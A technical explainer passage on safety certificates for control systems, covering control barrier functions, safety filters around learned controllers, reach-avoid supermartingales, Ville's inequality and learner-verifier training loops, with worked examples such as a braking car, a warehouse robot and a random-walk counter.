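| 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A small α makes the car brake early and gently, and a large one lets it brake late and hard.

The function h is a control barrier function only if every state has an available action that meets the condition. The car's h qualifies because full braking always meets the condition while h is at least zero. Ames and colleagues also give a converse for safe sets that are closed and bounded and whose boundary meets the gradient requirement. If some controller can keep the system inside such a set, the function that defines the set is a control barrier function.

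### A filter around any controller

The condition restricts the action regardless of its source, so an engineer can place a safety filter between any controller and the machine. The filter passes on a proposed action if it meets the condition and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does. In the car, the filter applies the proposed braking or the minimum from the table, whichever is greater. In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so finding the closest permitted action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

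The controller can be a neural network that nobody has examined. If the network accelerates towards the obstacle, the car still brakes in time. The proof no longer depends on the network, but it does depend on three other things.

- **The model.** The calculation assumes that speed and distance change as the equations describe. A slope or a trailer would change them.
- **The state estimate.** If the sensor reads five metres too far, the car may hit the obstacle at up to about 7 m/s.
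- **The actuators.** If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car that reaches h = 0 at 20 m/s will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

The controller can also be a person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights in September 2024 in which a barrier-based filter supervised the pilot of a modified F-16 fighter jet. As the aircraft neared a limit, the filter blended the pilot's commands with a pre-set turn. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the filter passed all 14 tests.

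The flights also showed that the aircraft doesn't always behave as the model predicts. The model describes the jet with eight numbers, treats it as a point mass and leaves out wind. In the model, g-force follows the command without overshooting, so capping the command at 4 g keeps the force within 4 g. In flight, the measured force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, which did no harm here but could not happen in the model.

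### Finding the function

The car's function came from school physics. Before neural networks, engineers mostly derived certificates like this from physical quantities such as energy or stopping distance, or used a computer to search among polynomials.

The search uses the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)², so it is never negative. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is very hard in general, but looking for a way to write it as a sum of squares is a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The engineer chooses a degree for B and leaves its coefficients open. She rewrites the three conditions as requirements that certain polynomials be sums of squares, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy them. If the solver finds none, the system may still be safe, because a higher degree might work and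 some polynomials are never negative even though they are not sums of squares.

The strict version of the third condition makes the search easier because any weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate, so the solver can search for one directly. The version that applies only where B = 0 contains products of unknown coefficients, so Prajna and Jadbabaie fix some coefficients while solving for the others, then swap. Ames and colleagues cite an alternating search of this kind that produced a barrier function for lane keeping and cruise control in a car. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so their answers may satisfy the conditions only approximately. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* describes how to convert these answers into fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly.

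The method requires the equations of motion to be polynomials. Changing variables or replacing the system with a polynomial overapproximation can sometimes meet this requirement, but a typical neural network controller is not a polynomial. The problem also grows quickly with the number of state variables. To show that a polynomial of degree four is a sum of squares, the solver fills in a symmetric matrix, which has 6 rows for two state variables, 66 for ten and 1,326 for fifty. The matrix for fifty variables has about 880,000 separate entries at degree four and about 274 million at degree six.

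Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, lists sum-of-squares methods among those for low-dimensional systems. Kim writes that for larger systems, engineers often guess a function and tune it. Others now train neural networks to serve as certificates. These networks can represent more complicated shapes but are harder to check.

### When no permitted action is left

Kim complains that many papers guess a function, run a filter with it and then claim the guarantee without checking that a permitted action always exists. He calls such a function a candidate. In his extreme example, a vehicle is touching a wall and moving towards it at the speed of light. This state counts as safe under h = *d* because the vehicle's distance from the wall is zero, even though no braking could stop it from going through the wall.

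Less extreme cases arise whenever a machine has inertia and limited force. The filter reaches a state where no available action meets the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds. According to Singletary and colleagues, there are systematic ways to construct safe sets when the actuators have no limits, but constructing them becomes quite difficult when they do. The exact solution comes from a partial differential equation that takes too much computation to solve for systems with many state variables.

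Kim simulated a robot with inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², moving among ten round obstacles, with 100 trials per setting. A simple rule that only checked the robot's predicted position a moment ahead led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. A barrier filter had no collisions when its two tuning constants, which play the role of α, were at most 2. With both set to 5, the robot braked too late and collided in 50% to 82% of trials, depending on its speed limit. Kim adds that a setting with no collisions in the trials has still not been proven safe.

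Kim also simulated robots without inertia, which stop as soon as the command is zero. These robots had no collisions even with the simple rule, so a filter's success on such a robot is weak evidence that it would work on a car.

One remedy is to let the filter relax the barrier condition when necessary. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) does this with a learned barrier condition and keeps the actuator limits fixed, so the optimisation problem always has a solution. In a racing task, the filter eliminated all unsafe episodes without lowering the success rate. But the barrier argument no longer applies wherever the filter relaxes the condition. The paper lists transfer to hardware as an open problem.

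### When the filter blocks the task

Suppose the controller steers the warehouse robot straight toward the packing bench and a shelf is in the way. The filter removes the part of each command that would carry the robot into the shelf. If the robot approaches the shelf head-on, the filter removes the whole command and the robot stands there forever. The robot is safe, but it fails a reach-avoid specification because it never reaches the bench.

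Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that such dead ends can be stable, meaning they draw in trajectories from nearby states. This can happen even in a linear system with a single convex obstacle. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied controllers that would reach their target from every state without a filter. Adding a filter can make the system get stuck, circle forever or move away without limit. The dead ends lie on the boundary of the safe set, and they stay in the same places whichever barrier function and α the engineer chooses for that set. For systems with two state variables and an unsafe region of limited size, the number of dead ends is odd, so there is always at least one, though it may trap only trajectories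 that start on a thin line of states.

An engineer who has proved that a controller reaches its target therefore has to prove it again once she adds the filter.

### A robot arm with a learned controller

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a barrier filter around π<sub>0.5</sub>, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The filter maps occupied space from sensor data and computes a function h that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. It then applies the barrier condition at points spread over the whole arm and any object in its grip.

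In 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task success rose slightly, from 49.1% to 55.5%, mainly because collisions ended fewer episodes early. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 18.3% to 52.1%. An older filter that protects only the gripper did about as well on that last measure, at 54.4%, but avoided collisions in only 73.0% of episodes. In one group of tasks, the new filter lowered task success from 49.5% to 39.0%, and some failures occurred when the network repeatedly directed the robot to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

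The team also ran the filter on a real arm, with a version of the network trained to put a banana in a bowl on a table without obstacles. The arm did the job in clutter without a collision. In another trial, it did so twice while a person and a ball kept getting in the way. The paper gives no collision rate for these demonstrations.

Wilkinson and colleagues proved that the arm and the object it holds never touch an obstacle if the filter's condition holds at every sample point, the points are close enough together, the map includes every obstacle, the object doesn't slip, and the joints move at the commanded speeds. The proof doesn't cover the network or show that the arm finishes its task. In simulation, 8.8% of episodes still had a collision. The team attributes these collisions to obstacles that the sensors never saw, objects that slipped, and contacts in the simulator that made the joints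 deviate from their commanded speeds.

An arm modeled as following speed commands exactly has no inertia, so it belongs to Kim's easy class as long as nothing else moves. Moving obstacles make the problem harder because h can fall even while the arm stands still. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an obstacle can approach too fast for the arm to avoid. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a similar filter, which reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 65.62% to 27.27%.

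### Disturbances without a limit

All these proofs assume that disturbances stay within some range. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when they don't. At each step, the next state is the controller's action plus a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the system is safe while the state is between −1 and 1. The best action is always 0, but even then each step has about a 32% chance of taking the state outside that range, so the chance of staying safe for ten steps is about 2%.

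If wheel slips can be of any size, no controller can keep this system safe forever, so no barrier function can prove that it stays safe. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) state in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that such a system leaves its safe set in finite time with probability 1 if the set is of limited size and the noise never dies away, as in the example. An engineer can assume a limit on the disturbance, and her proof then holds as long as the disturbance stays within that limit. Otherwise, she has to give up certainty and bound the probability of failure, usually with a supermartingale.

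## How does a supermartingale bound the probability of failure?

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) compares it to a player's fortune in an unfair game. The player may win any particular bet, but on average each bet leaves her with no more than she had before.

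Suppose she arrives with £10, can't borrow, and may go on betting forever. Her chance of ever holding £100 is at most 10%, whatever stakes she chooses. In general, if a supermartingale is never negative and starts at *v*, then for every level *L* above zero,

Pr[ the process ever reaches *L* ] ≤ *v*/*L*.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939, and it now carries the name Ville's inequality.

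To prove the bound, suppose the player stops as soon as she has £100. Stopping can't turn a losing game into a winning one, so after any number of bets her expected fortune is still at most £10. Let *q* be the probability that she has reached £100 by then. Those cases contribute at least 100*q* to the expectation, and the other cases contribute at least zero because she can't be in debt. So 100*q* ≤ 10, and *q* is at most 0.1 however many bets she has made.

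The inequality covers the whole endless game at once. A separate 10% bound for each bet would not help, because ten such bounds already add up to 100%. No smaller bound holds for every such game. If the player stakes everything she has on a fair coin each time, her £10 becomes £80 with probability 1/8, which is exactly 10/80.

To apply this to safety, an engineer looks for a function of the state that behaves like the player's fortune while the system runs and is large in every unsafe state. The system can then reach an unsafe state only if the function's value becomes large, which is unlikely for the same reason that a long winning streak is.

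### The four conditions

Žikelić and colleagues also wanted the function to prove that the system reaches its target. They call a function that does both a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. Take a reach-avoid specification with a threshold *p* below 1. A continuous function V of the state is a RASM if

1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x (nonnegativity),
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state x (the starting condition),
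3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − *p*) for every unsafe state x (the safety condition), and
4. there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, in every state x outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − *p*), the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε (the decrease condition).

The expectation in the decrease condition averages over the random disturbance, with the controller choosing the action. If such a V exists, the controller meets the specification, which sets no deadline for reaching the target.

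The warehouse robot's threshold is 0.95, so 1/(1 − *p*) is 20. V must be at most 1 in the loading bay and at least 20 on the staff walkway, and it must fall on average at every step until the robot reaches the bench. For a threshold of 0.99, V would have to be at least 100 on the walkway, and for 0.999 at least 1,000.

V only has to fall on average, so a wheel slip may raise it. Some trajectories can therefore climb out of a level set, which cannot happen with a Lyapunov function. The probability that a trajectory reaches the unsafe level is at most the starting level divided by the unsafe level.

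### The proof

We can track one trip of the robot with a number X, recorded at each step. X equals the current value of V until the robot reaches the bench or V reaches 20. After that, X stays fixed at 0 if the robot reached the bench first, or at 20 if V reached 20 first.

X is a supermartingale. Before it freezes, V falls by at least ε on average. Freezing replaces V with 0 at the bench, or with 20 where V is 20 or more, and neither replacement is larger than the V it replaces. After it freezes, X doesn't change.

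Avoidance follows from Ville's inequality. X is never negative and starts at 1 or below, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. V is at least 20 everywhere on the walkway, so if the robot enters the walkway before reaching the bench, X must reach 20. The chance that the robot enters the walkway first is therefore at most 5%.

This still allows a robot to circle between two shelves forever with V at a harmless level. The strict decrease rules that out, because each step of an unfinished trip lowers the expected value of X by at least ε, and X can't go below zero. The expected number of steps before X freezes is therefore at most V(x<sub>0</sub>)/ε, where x<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. Since this is finite, X freezes with probability 1. At most 5% of trips freeze at 20, so at least 95% freeze at 0, meaning the robot reached the bench safely.

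The paper's appendix gives the bound on the expected number of steps as V(x<sub>0</sub>), omitting the division by ε. This can't be right, since it would mean every system with a RASM finishes in one step on average. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires the expected number of steps to be finite. Kushner published the correct form in 1974.

### What goes wrong without each condition

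V must be nonnegative because negative values at the target could otherwise offset large values at unsafe states. Suppose a system starts in a state with V = 1 and jumps to either the target or an unsafe state, each with probability 1/2. If V is −100 at the target and 100 at the unsafe state, its expected next value is 0, which is lower than 1. The other three conditions then hold with *p* = 0.99, even though the system fails half the time.

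The starting condition only sets the scale of V, since dividing V by its largest starting value always brings that value to 1. The bound depends on how many times larger V is on the unsafe set than at the start. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes this explicit for systems whose state can jump on contact. If V is at least λ on the unsafe set, the chance of success from any state x with V(x) below λ is at least 1 − V(x)/λ, so one certificate gives a separate guarantee for each such state. The proof freezes V in the same way, with an extra step to show that no run has infinitely many contacts in a finite time.

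Without the safety condition, V could be the number of steps the robot has left, and it would fall even if the robot took the short cut through the walkway on every trip.

If V rises on average, it isn't a supermartingale and Ville's inequality doesn't apply. If V stays level, the inequality still applies, but the robot may never arrive. For example, a robot parked in the loading bay, where V = 1, satisfies every condition except the strict decrease. The decrease also has to be at least some fixed ε. Otherwise V could start at 1, drop by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, and never fall below 1/2.

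V does not need to decrease inside the target, because the robot has already succeeded there, or where V is above 1/(1 − *p*), because the trip already counts as a failure in the proof.

A threshold of exactly 1 would require V to be infinite on the unsafe set, because 1/(1 − *p*) would have a zero denominator. Žikelić and colleagues assume a closed and bounded state space, on which a continuous V has a finite maximum, so V can't meet this requirement. Setting V to 0 at the start would make Ville's bound zero, but V would then have to fall below zero, which it can't do. If there are no unsafe states, the safety condition disappears, and a function that falls by ε everywhere outside the target proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1.

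The definition also makes a less obvious assumption, that the system never leaves the state space on which V is defined. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang, Žikelić and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem fails if a disturbance can push the system out of that space, since V has no value there. Many systems have no bounded region that they are sure to stay in. The remedy is to extend V beyond the state space and require it to be at least 1/(1 − *p*) there, so that leaving counts as a failure.

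### A walk on the whole numbers

Suppose a counter starts at 3. At each step it goes down by one with probability 0.6 and up by one with probability 0.4. The target is 0, where the counter stops, and any value of 10 or more is unsafe.

This system is simple enough to solve exactly. Let *f*(x) be the probability of reaching 10 before 0 from x. Then *f*(0) = 0, *f*(10) = 1, and in between *f*(x) = 0.6 *f*(x − 1) + 0.4 *f*(x + 1). The solution is

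*f*(x) = (1.5<sup>x</sup> − 1)/(1.5<sup>10</sup> − 1).

From 3 this is 2.375/56.67, or about 0.042, so the counter succeeds with probability 0.958.

Suppose an engineer doesn't know this and tries the simplest certificate, V = x/3. It is never negative, equals 1 at the start, and is at least 10/3 on the unsafe numbers. On average, the counter falls by 0.2 per step, so V falls by 1/15. All four conditions hold when 1/(1 − *p*) is 10/3, which gives *p* = 0.70.

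The bound is far too low because a straight line puts 10 only 10/3 times as high as 3. The counter drifts downwards, so a climb of seven is much less likely than that ratio suggests. A steeper function fits better:

V = (1.4<sup>x</sup> − 1)/(1.4<sup>3</sup> − 1).

After one step, the expected value of 1.4<sup>x</sup> is 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6/1.4, or about 0.989, times its present value. V therefore falls by at least 0.009 per step on average. At *x* = 10, V is about 16, so *p* is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94.

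Any other base between 1 and 1.5 works the same way. The table also gives V(x<sub>0</sub>)/ε, which bounds the average number of steps until the counter reaches 0 or 10.

| Certificate | Certified probability of success | ε | Bound on average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/3 | 0.700 | 0.067 | 15 |
| Base 1.2 | 0.860 | 0.033 | 30 |
| Base 1.4 | 0.938 | 0.0092 | 109 |
| Base 1.45 | 0.949 | 0.0044 | 228 |
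| Base 1.49 | 0.956 | 0.00085 | 1,178 |
| Exact value | 0.958 | – | 12.9 |

As the base approaches 1.5, the certified probability approaches the exact one and ε approaches zero. At 1.5, V stays constant on average, so it isn't a RASM. At 1.6, V rises on average, so it isn't a RASM either, and an engineer who overlooked this would report a false success probability of 0.972.

Kushner found the same pattern in a feedback system that measures its state only at random moments. He used powers of the distance from the resting point as Lyapunov functions. Higher powers gave better bounds on how far the system strays, but the function usually stopped decreasing on average once the power was high enough.

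The certificate with the tightest bound on the probability of failure has the loosest bound on time. The straight-line certificate bounds the average run at 15 steps, close to the true 12.9, while the bound from the certificate with base 1.49 is more than a thousand. The engineer can use the base 1.49 certificate to bound the probability of failure and the straight line to bound the time.

She can also use a certificate in the middle of a run. With base 1.4, the certificate guarantees a success probability of at least 0.94 when the counter is at 3 and 0.99 when it is at 1. If she sees that the counter has climbed to 7, the guarantee drops to 0.66, though the exact probability there is 0.72.

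### Loose certificates

Every certified probability in the table is correct. The counter succeeds with probability at least 0.956, so it also succeeds with probability at least 0.70. Mazouz and colleagues describe reach-avoid certificates in general as conservative lower bounds on the exact probability of success. A poor certificate gives the engineer less information, but it never makes an unsafe system look safe.

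The bound can be loose, though, so a safe system may get a low certified probability. A certified probability of 0.70 means that the system's probability of failure is at most 0.30, and the true value may be lower. A controller certified at 0.80 may therefore be better than one certified at 0.90 if its bound is looser.

As with the search among polynomials, failing to find a certificate is not evidence that the system is unsafe. Suppose the specification requires 0.95 and the engineer searches only among straight lines. The best line, x/3, doesn't prove a bound that high, so she finds no certificate even though the counter meets the specification. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, notes that most methods of this kind can't distinguish a system that violates its specification from one whose certificate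 the search missed.

The proven bound can be far below the true probability. In *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) analysed a program that adds up 500 random numbers between 0 and 1. They proved that the total lies between 200 and 300 with probability at least 0.84. The total has an average of 250 and a standard deviation of about 6.5, so both ends of that range are more than seven standard deviations from the average, and the true probability is practically 1.

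### Where RASMs came from

The mathematician Harold Kushner began extending Lyapunov's method to random systems in the 1960s. His 1974 article, written for economists, presents both halves of the later RASM proof. If V falls on average inside a level set, the system leaves that set with probability at most V(x)/λ, where λ is the level at its edge. If V falls on average by at least ε everywhere outside some set, the system always returns to that set, in an average of at most V(x)/ε steps. Kushner did not combine the two results into a statement about reaching one set before another. He was interested in questions such as whether a price settles down. He thought that under constant random shocks it usually would not, and that it was more realistic to hope it would keep returning to some range.

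A stochastic barrier function is a nonnegative supermartingale that is small on the starting states and large on the unsafe ones, so Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas set out these functions in a 2007 paper, along with the version for systems without randomness. A stochastic barrier function can't show that the system reaches a target. A RASM with no target and with ε = 0 is exactly such a function.

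Such a function is also no use when the system is certain to become unsafe eventually, as under unbounded disturbances. One alternative is to bound the probability of failure only up to a deadline. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) describes how earlier work relaxed the supermartingale condition for this purpose, letting the function grow on average at up to a constant rate. In discrete steps, if V grows by at most *c* per step on average, its chance of reaching *L* within *N* steps is at most (V(x<sub>0</sub>) + *cN*)/*L*. With V(x<sub>0</sub>) = 1, *c* = 0.01 and *L* = 100, the bound is 11% for 1,000 steps, but by 9,900 steps it reaches 100% and is uninformative. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) credits Kushner with the finite-time bound as well.

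The other half came to RASMs from computer science. To prove that a loop ends, programmers have long used a quantity that drops on every pass and can't drop forever. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan adapted this to programs that make random choices. In one of their examples, a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare. On each pass of the loop, the tortoise moves one unit, and with probability 1/2 the hare jumps a random distance between 0 and 10. The loop ends when the hare is in front.

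The tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5 per pass on average, because the hare gains 2.5 and the tortoise 1. The loop therefore ends with probability 1, although it could run forever if the hare never jumped. The hare can overshoot by at most 9 units, so the lead falls by at most 39 in total, and the average number of passes is at most 39/1.5 = 26. A ranking supermartingale is a quantity like this lead, which falls by at least a fixed amount on average and has a lower limit.

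*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) applied ranking supermartingales to neural network controllers. They proved that a system reaches a chosen region with probability 1 and stays there, provided that it can't leave the region once inside. They also bounded the time the system takes to reach the region. They presented this bound as something stochastic Lyapunov functions could not provide, but Kushner's bound on the return time is essentially the same result.

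The definition of a ranking supermartingale places no condition on unsafe states. One can still try to derive a safety bound afterwards by checking how high the function is on the unsafe set. For the counter, V = x is a valid ranking supermartingale, and rescaling it gives a weak bound of 0.70. Žikelić and colleagues compared this approach with RASMs, which by definition must be high on the unsafe set. On a simulated pendulum, RASMs raised the highest certified probability from 47.9% to 92.1%. On a collision-avoidance task, the older approach failed and RASMs certified 90.4%.

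Another option is to use a barrier function for safety and a separate ranking supermartingale for arrival. For the counter, this works better than a RASM. The exact function *f* proves that the chance of failure is at most 0.042, V = x proves that every run ends, and together they certify the full 0.958. But Cao and colleagues show that this pair works only if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever, including after it reaches the target. The counter meets this requirement only because it stops at 0. A robot that delivers its box but eventually rolls onto the walkway doesn't meet it, though it may satisfy a reach-avoid specification.

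Xue describes an earlier type of certificate than RASMs for reach-avoid specifications without a deadline, which he and others obtained by loosening the equations for the exact probability of success. With RASMs, Žikelić and colleagues introduced a single function that handles both requirements and doesn't need polynomial equations of motion, so a neural network can certify another neural network. RASMs are less convenient than the sum-of-squares methods in one respect, because their decrease condition applies only where V itself is below a certain level. The region to check therefore depends on the unknown function, and Cao and colleagues note that this makes the search nonlinear.

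### What the probability refers to

The probability in a RASM theorem is over runs of the model. Žikelić and colleagues fix the equations of motion, the controller and the distribution of the disturbances. Together with a starting state, these determine the probability of every set of trajectories. For the counter, "at least 0.94" means that in a very large number of simulated runs from 3, at least about 94% would reach 0 without touching 10.

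Test results come with a confidence level because the tester may have had a lucky sample, but the theorem's bound doesn't need one. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan likewise contrast their guaranteed bounds with those from statistical methods, which hold with high confidence. The remaining 6% is the risk that the modelled disturbances push the counter up to 10, and there is no further chance that the bound itself is wrong.

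The figure also does not measure how likely the model is to be right. An engineer who is 90% sure of her model, and knows nothing about what happens if it is wrong, can only count on success with probability 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85. A controller certified at 0.999 would raise this to about 0.90, and no certificate based on the same model could raise it above 0.90.

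## How are a neural controller and its certificate trained and checked?

The counter is simple enough for an engineer to guess a certificate and check it by hand. A neural controller for even a small pendulum can have about 17,000 weights, and nobody can write down a suitable V by looking at them. Žikelić and colleagues instead use a program that trains a second neural network to serve as V, checks whether it is a RASM, and trains it further on the states where the check failed. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, surveys this method, which builds on similar train-and-check loops for systems without randomness.

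### The learner-verifier loop

The program goes through these steps:

1. It trains a controller by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and favouring those that earn more reward.
2. It lays a grid over the state space and lists the grid points in the starting set, those in the unsafe set and those outside the target.
3. It trains V on these lists.
4. It checks the RASM conditions over the whole state space, including the states between the grid points.
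5. If the check succeeds, it returns the guarantee. If the check fails, it adds the offending states to the lists, trains both networks again, makes the grid finer and goes back to step 4.

If time runs out first, the program returns "unknown".

In step 1 the controller receives a reward of 1 for each time step in the target set and −1 for each time step in the unsafe set. The loop then starts from a sensible controller, which helps because training two networks together from scratch can be unstable.

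In step 3 the program adjusts V to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly V breaks the RASM conditions. V can't break the nonnegativity condition, because its last layer applies a function whose output is always positive. Each of the other conditions adds a penalty to the loss. For the warehouse robot, V has to be at most 1 in the loading bay and at least 20 on the walkway. If V's highest value at the listed states in the bay is 1.3, the penalty is 0.3. If its lowest value at the listed states on the walkway is 17, the penalty is 3.

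For the decrease condition, the program takes each listed state outside the target, draws 16 random disturbances and averages V over the 16 resulting next states. If V is 5 now, averages 5.1 after the step and has to fall by at least 0.1, that state contributes 0.2. The penalty is the mean contribution of all the listed states. The program can reduce the penalty by reshaping V or by changing the controller's actions, and it does both in step 5. V's learning rate is ten times the controller's, so the controller changes more slowly.

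The proof comes entirely from step 4. Even a loss of zero would prove nothing, because the loss covers only the listed states and 16 samples can miss an important disturbance. If one step in twenty brings a bad wheel slip, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 samples includes it.

### Why a high reward is not a proof

A high reward does not guarantee that a controller satisfies the specification, because the reward in step 1 can be higher for a trip that violates it than for one that satisfies it. The training algorithm discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay. If the robot stays at the bench once it arrives, a clean run that arrives at step 400 earns a total of about 1.8. The short cut arrives at step 350 and earns about 3.0 before any penalty. Spending five steps on the walkway from step 210 violates the specification but subtracts only about 0.6, so the short cut still earns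 more than the clean run, at about 2.4.

A better reward would be 1 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise, with the run ending at the bench or the walkway. Without discounting, the average reward would then equal the probability of success. But the algorithm only estimates this average from trial runs, and the estimate doesn't bound the probability of failure from every starting state. Chatterjee and colleagues note that most safety-focused reinforcement learning methods optimise expected reward and pursue safety only empirically.

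Another approach is to maximise the reward while limiting an average cost. This also allows bad trips as long as they are rare. For example, if the limit is an average of one second on the walkway per trip, one trip in sixty could spend a minute there. Žikelić and colleagues consider such methods less suitable for safety-critical systems because their constraints hold only in expectation.

A RASM also involves an expectation, but its decrease condition must hold separately at every relevant state. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of failure. The condition is difficult to check because there are infinitely many such states.

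### From grid points to every state

Checking a finite grid of points is enough if the functions involved change little between neighbouring points. A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If V has Lipschitz constant 5, moving the state by 0.01 changes V by at most 0.05. Žikelić and colleagues measure distance by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all the coordinates, so a move of 0.1 along each of two axes has length 0.2.

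Let L<sub>V</sub>, L<sub>π</sub> and L<sub>f</sub> be Lipschitz constants of V, the controller and the equations of motion. The mesh τ is a distance such that every state x lies within τ of some grid point.

- The controller's actions at the two states differ by at most L<sub>π</sub>τ.
- State and action together therefore differ by at most (L<sub>π</sub> + 1)τ, and under the same disturbance the next states differ by at most L<sub>f</sub>(L<sub>π</sub> + 1)τ.
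- V at the next states differs by at most L<sub>V</sub>L<sub>f</sub>(L<sub>π</sub> + 1)τ. Since this holds for every disturbance, it also holds for the expected values.
- V at the present states differs by at most L<sub>V</sub>τ.

Moving from the grid point to x can therefore reduce the expected decrease by at most τK, where

K = L<sub>V</sub>(L<sub>f</sub>(L<sub>π</sub> + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK on average at the grid point, it also falls on average at x. The program checks this stricter condition at every relevant grid point. The smallest surplus over τK is the ε in the definition of a RASM, and it is positive because there are only finitely many grid points.

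Suppose L<sub>V</sub> = 5, L<sub>f</sub> = 1.2 and L<sub>π</sub> = 4. Then K = 5 × (1.2 × 5 + 1) = 35. If the smallest decrease in V at any grid point is 0.1, the mesh has to be below 0.1/35, or about 0.003.

In a square state space with sides of length 2, each grid point can cover a small square of side τ around it, because the corners of that small square are exactly τ away in the L1 norm. The grid then needs 700 points along each side, or about 490,000 in all. With four state variables, the distance to a corner adds up over four axes, so the small cubes have to be half as wide. The grid then needs 1,400 points along each axis, or nearly four trillion in all. At a million points per second, the check would take half a second in two dimensions and 44 days in four.

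A grid point can fail the check for different reasons. If V rises there on average, V isn't a RASM and needs more training. If V falls, but by less than τK, a finer grid may be enough. With K = 35 and a mesh of 0.01, V has to fall by 0.35, so a fall of 0.2 fails. Halving the mesh lowers the requirement to 0.175, and the same point passes. After every failed check, the program of Žikelić and colleagues goes back to training and also refines the whole grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that refines only the cells that failed, and returns to training when it finds a grid point where V actually breaks a condition.

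### The cost of a steep certificate

A smaller K allows a coarser grid, so the program adds a penalty for large Lipschitz constants to the loss. But V can't be arbitrarily flat, because it must be at most 1 on the starting set and at least 1/(1 − *p*) on the unsafe set. Badings and colleagues point out that if the two sets are a distance D apart, V's Lipschitz constant L<sub>V</sub> must be at least (1/(1 − *p*) − 1)/D.

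The table shows the result for the square when D = 1, L<sub>f</sub> and L<sub>π</sub> are unchanged, and the smallest decrease in V is still 0.1.

| Threshold *p* | Smallest possible L<sub>V</sub> | K | Mesh | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 28 | 0.0036 | 310,000 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 133 | 0.00075 | 7.1 million |
| 0.99 | 99 | 693 | 0.00014 | 190 million |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6,993 | 0.000014 | 20 billion |

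A steeper V may also fall faster, which would help, but in the starting set V lies between 0 and 1, so it can't fall by more than 1 per step. K applies there too, even though it is set by the steepest part of V. Badings and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training a network to represent the logarithm of V.

The program also needs a Lipschitz constant for each of its networks. Computing the smallest one exactly is intractable, so Žikelić and colleagues use an upper bound, which is the product of one number for each layer. A layer's number is the most that its outputs can change in total when one input changes by 1.

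An example from Badings and colleagues shows how loose this bound can be. A small network takes inputs *a* and *b*, computes 4*a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and replaces negative results with zero. It then adds the first result to twice the second. Changing *a* by 1 changes the two results by at most 4 + 1 = 5 in total, and the last step can at most double a change, so the bound is 5 × 2 = 10. But one result rises with *a* while the other falls, so their effects on the output never add up. The true constant is 4, which a refined method in the same paper finds. A bound of 10 for V instead of 4 would make K two and a half times as large, so the grid would need about 6 times as many points in two dimensions and 39 times as many in four.

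### Bounds for whole regions

The starting and safety conditions involve only V, so the program can check them without K. It divides the state space into cells and computes a range for each cell that must contain every value of V there. To do this, it uses interval bound propagation, which sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2, then 2*a* − *b* lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The program repeats this for every unit in every layer until it has a range for V.

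The top of V's range must be at most 1 in each cell that touches the starting set, and the bottom must be at least 1/(1 − *p*) in each cell that touches the unsafe set. V doesn't have to decrease in cells where the bottom of its range is above 1/(1 − *p*).

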